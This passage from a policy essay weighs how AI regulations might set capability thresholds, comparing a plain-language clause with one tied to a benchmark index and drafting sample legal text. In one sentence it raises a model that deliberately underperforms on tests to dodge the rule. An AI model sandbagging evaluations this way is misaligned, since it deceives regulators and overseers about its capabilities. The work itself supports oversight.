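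Frequent revision is probably unavoidable. For example, the fuller list of benchmarks includes part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI declared unfit for measuring coding ability a few months after the study appeared. But revision makes it harder for companies to plan, and if the regulator changes the tests and the reference together, nobody can tell whether the rule has become stricter. Changing them one at a time would avoid the second problem.

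The proposal also covers only capability, as its authors acknowledge. A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), points out that a model can be behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Vanschoren would add tests of harmful behaviour and reserve the most expensive ones for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This is a sensible way to limit costs, though he also says many safety benchmarks are still at an early stage.

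### Two draft clauses

A threshold in human terms might read:

> A developer must apply the safeguards in Annex A before it deploys a model that can, without help, carry out a cyberattack that would take a skilled professional two working days.

A threshold in index terms might read:

> A developer must apply the safeguards in Annex A before deploying a model that scores 160 or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

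Anyone can follow the first clause, but it doesn't say who counts as skilled, how often the model must succeed, or how well defended the target is. A judge could at least start from the ordinary meaning of the words. The second clause looks more precise, yet it leaves even more undecided:

| What the index clause must fix | Why |
|---|---|
| Version | GPT-5.5 Pro went from 159 to 161.7 without changing |
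| Benchmark list | Adding coding tests would favour models that are good at coding |
| Anchor models | A different pair would change what 160 means |
| Who fits the index | A private organisation could otherwise change the law by changing its code |
| Test conditions | A better harness can raise a score by several points |
| How uncertainty counts | Many models near the line have intervals on both sides of it |
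| When it is revised | Old benchmarks saturate, but constant changes would make the rule unpredictable |

The most important choice may be how the rule treats uncertainty. In Epoch's September table, the 90% interval is 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. A rule with a threshold of 160 covers both models if it uses the central score, but neither if the lower end of the interval has to reach 160. If only the upper end has to reach 160, the rule would probably also cover the standard GPT-5.5, whose central score is 158.6.

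Whether a rule uses the lower or upper end of the interval also affects how companies behave, because less testing usually means a wider interval. If the rule uses the lower end, a company can stay below the threshold by giving testers little to work with. Using the upper end is safer because more testing then becomes the company's best way to show that the rule shouldn't apply. However, it will impose safeguards on some models that don't need them, and it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately underperforms, which could still get a low score with a narrow interval.

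With these gaps filled, the clause might read:

> 1. If the upper end of a model's 90% interval on the index in Annex B is 160 or more, the developer must apply the safeguards in Annex A before deploying the model or using it for research.
> 2. The regulator calculates the index using the benchmarks, code and test conditions in Annex B, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
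> 3. The regulator may publish a new edition every January and July, after testing at least ten recent models on both the old and the new benchmarks.
> 4. A new edition does not end a duty that already applies to a model, but the regulator may end that duty after a full assessment.

The annexes would run to many pages, and few politicians would read them. That isn't unusual for technical law, but someone still has to explain why the line is at 160. The most useful explanation would describe what models near the line have done. For example, GPT-5.5 took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Readers can see why that result might be worrying without knowing statistics or how long the task would take a person. The explanation should also mention that the network had no defenders.

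The survey by Schuett and colleagues asked experts what they wanted from thresholds but did not test how well anyone understood one, so it doesn't show whether officials would read either clause correctly. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving officials each clause with the results for five models, asking which models it covers and what those models can do, and comparing how many mistakes each clause produces.
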